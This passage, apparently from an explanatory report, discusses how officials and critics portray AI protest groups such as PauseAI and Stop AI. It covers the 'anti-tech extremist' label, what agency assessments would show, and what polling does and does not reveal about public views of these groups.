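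Jacobin's *Critics of AI Aren’t Anti-Tech Extremists* (2026) argues that officials are exaggerating the threat to datacenters and that the "anti-tech extremist" label is a shortcut to silencing critics. Jacobin is a socialist magazine critical of technology companies, but Lubrano, who studies extremists, has a similar fear. According to AlterNet, he told The Guardian that governments still had a chance to avoid the mistakes they had made with other kinds of extremism, but added, "Something tells me that we're not off to a great start."

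It is unclear whether any agency has assessed PauseAI, PauseAI US or Stop AI by name. A general warning about attacks on datacenters is a reason to guard them, but it isn't evidence of whether a particular group keeps its promises. Evidence from an agency that one of these groups was secretly encouraging violence would count for much more than anything the group's critics or friends have said.

### What the public thinks

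No known survey measures public opinion of these groups. The surveys that Platformer cites are about AI itself. In one, a majority of voters thought that AI was advancing too quickly and that superintelligence would be mostly harmful. That suggests support for PauseAI's cause, but people who want AI to slow down may still think that those marching for a slowdown are dangerous, or may never have heard of them. Pollsters could usefully ask whether people can tell PauseAI from Stop AI, and whether they believe either group when it says it rejects violence.
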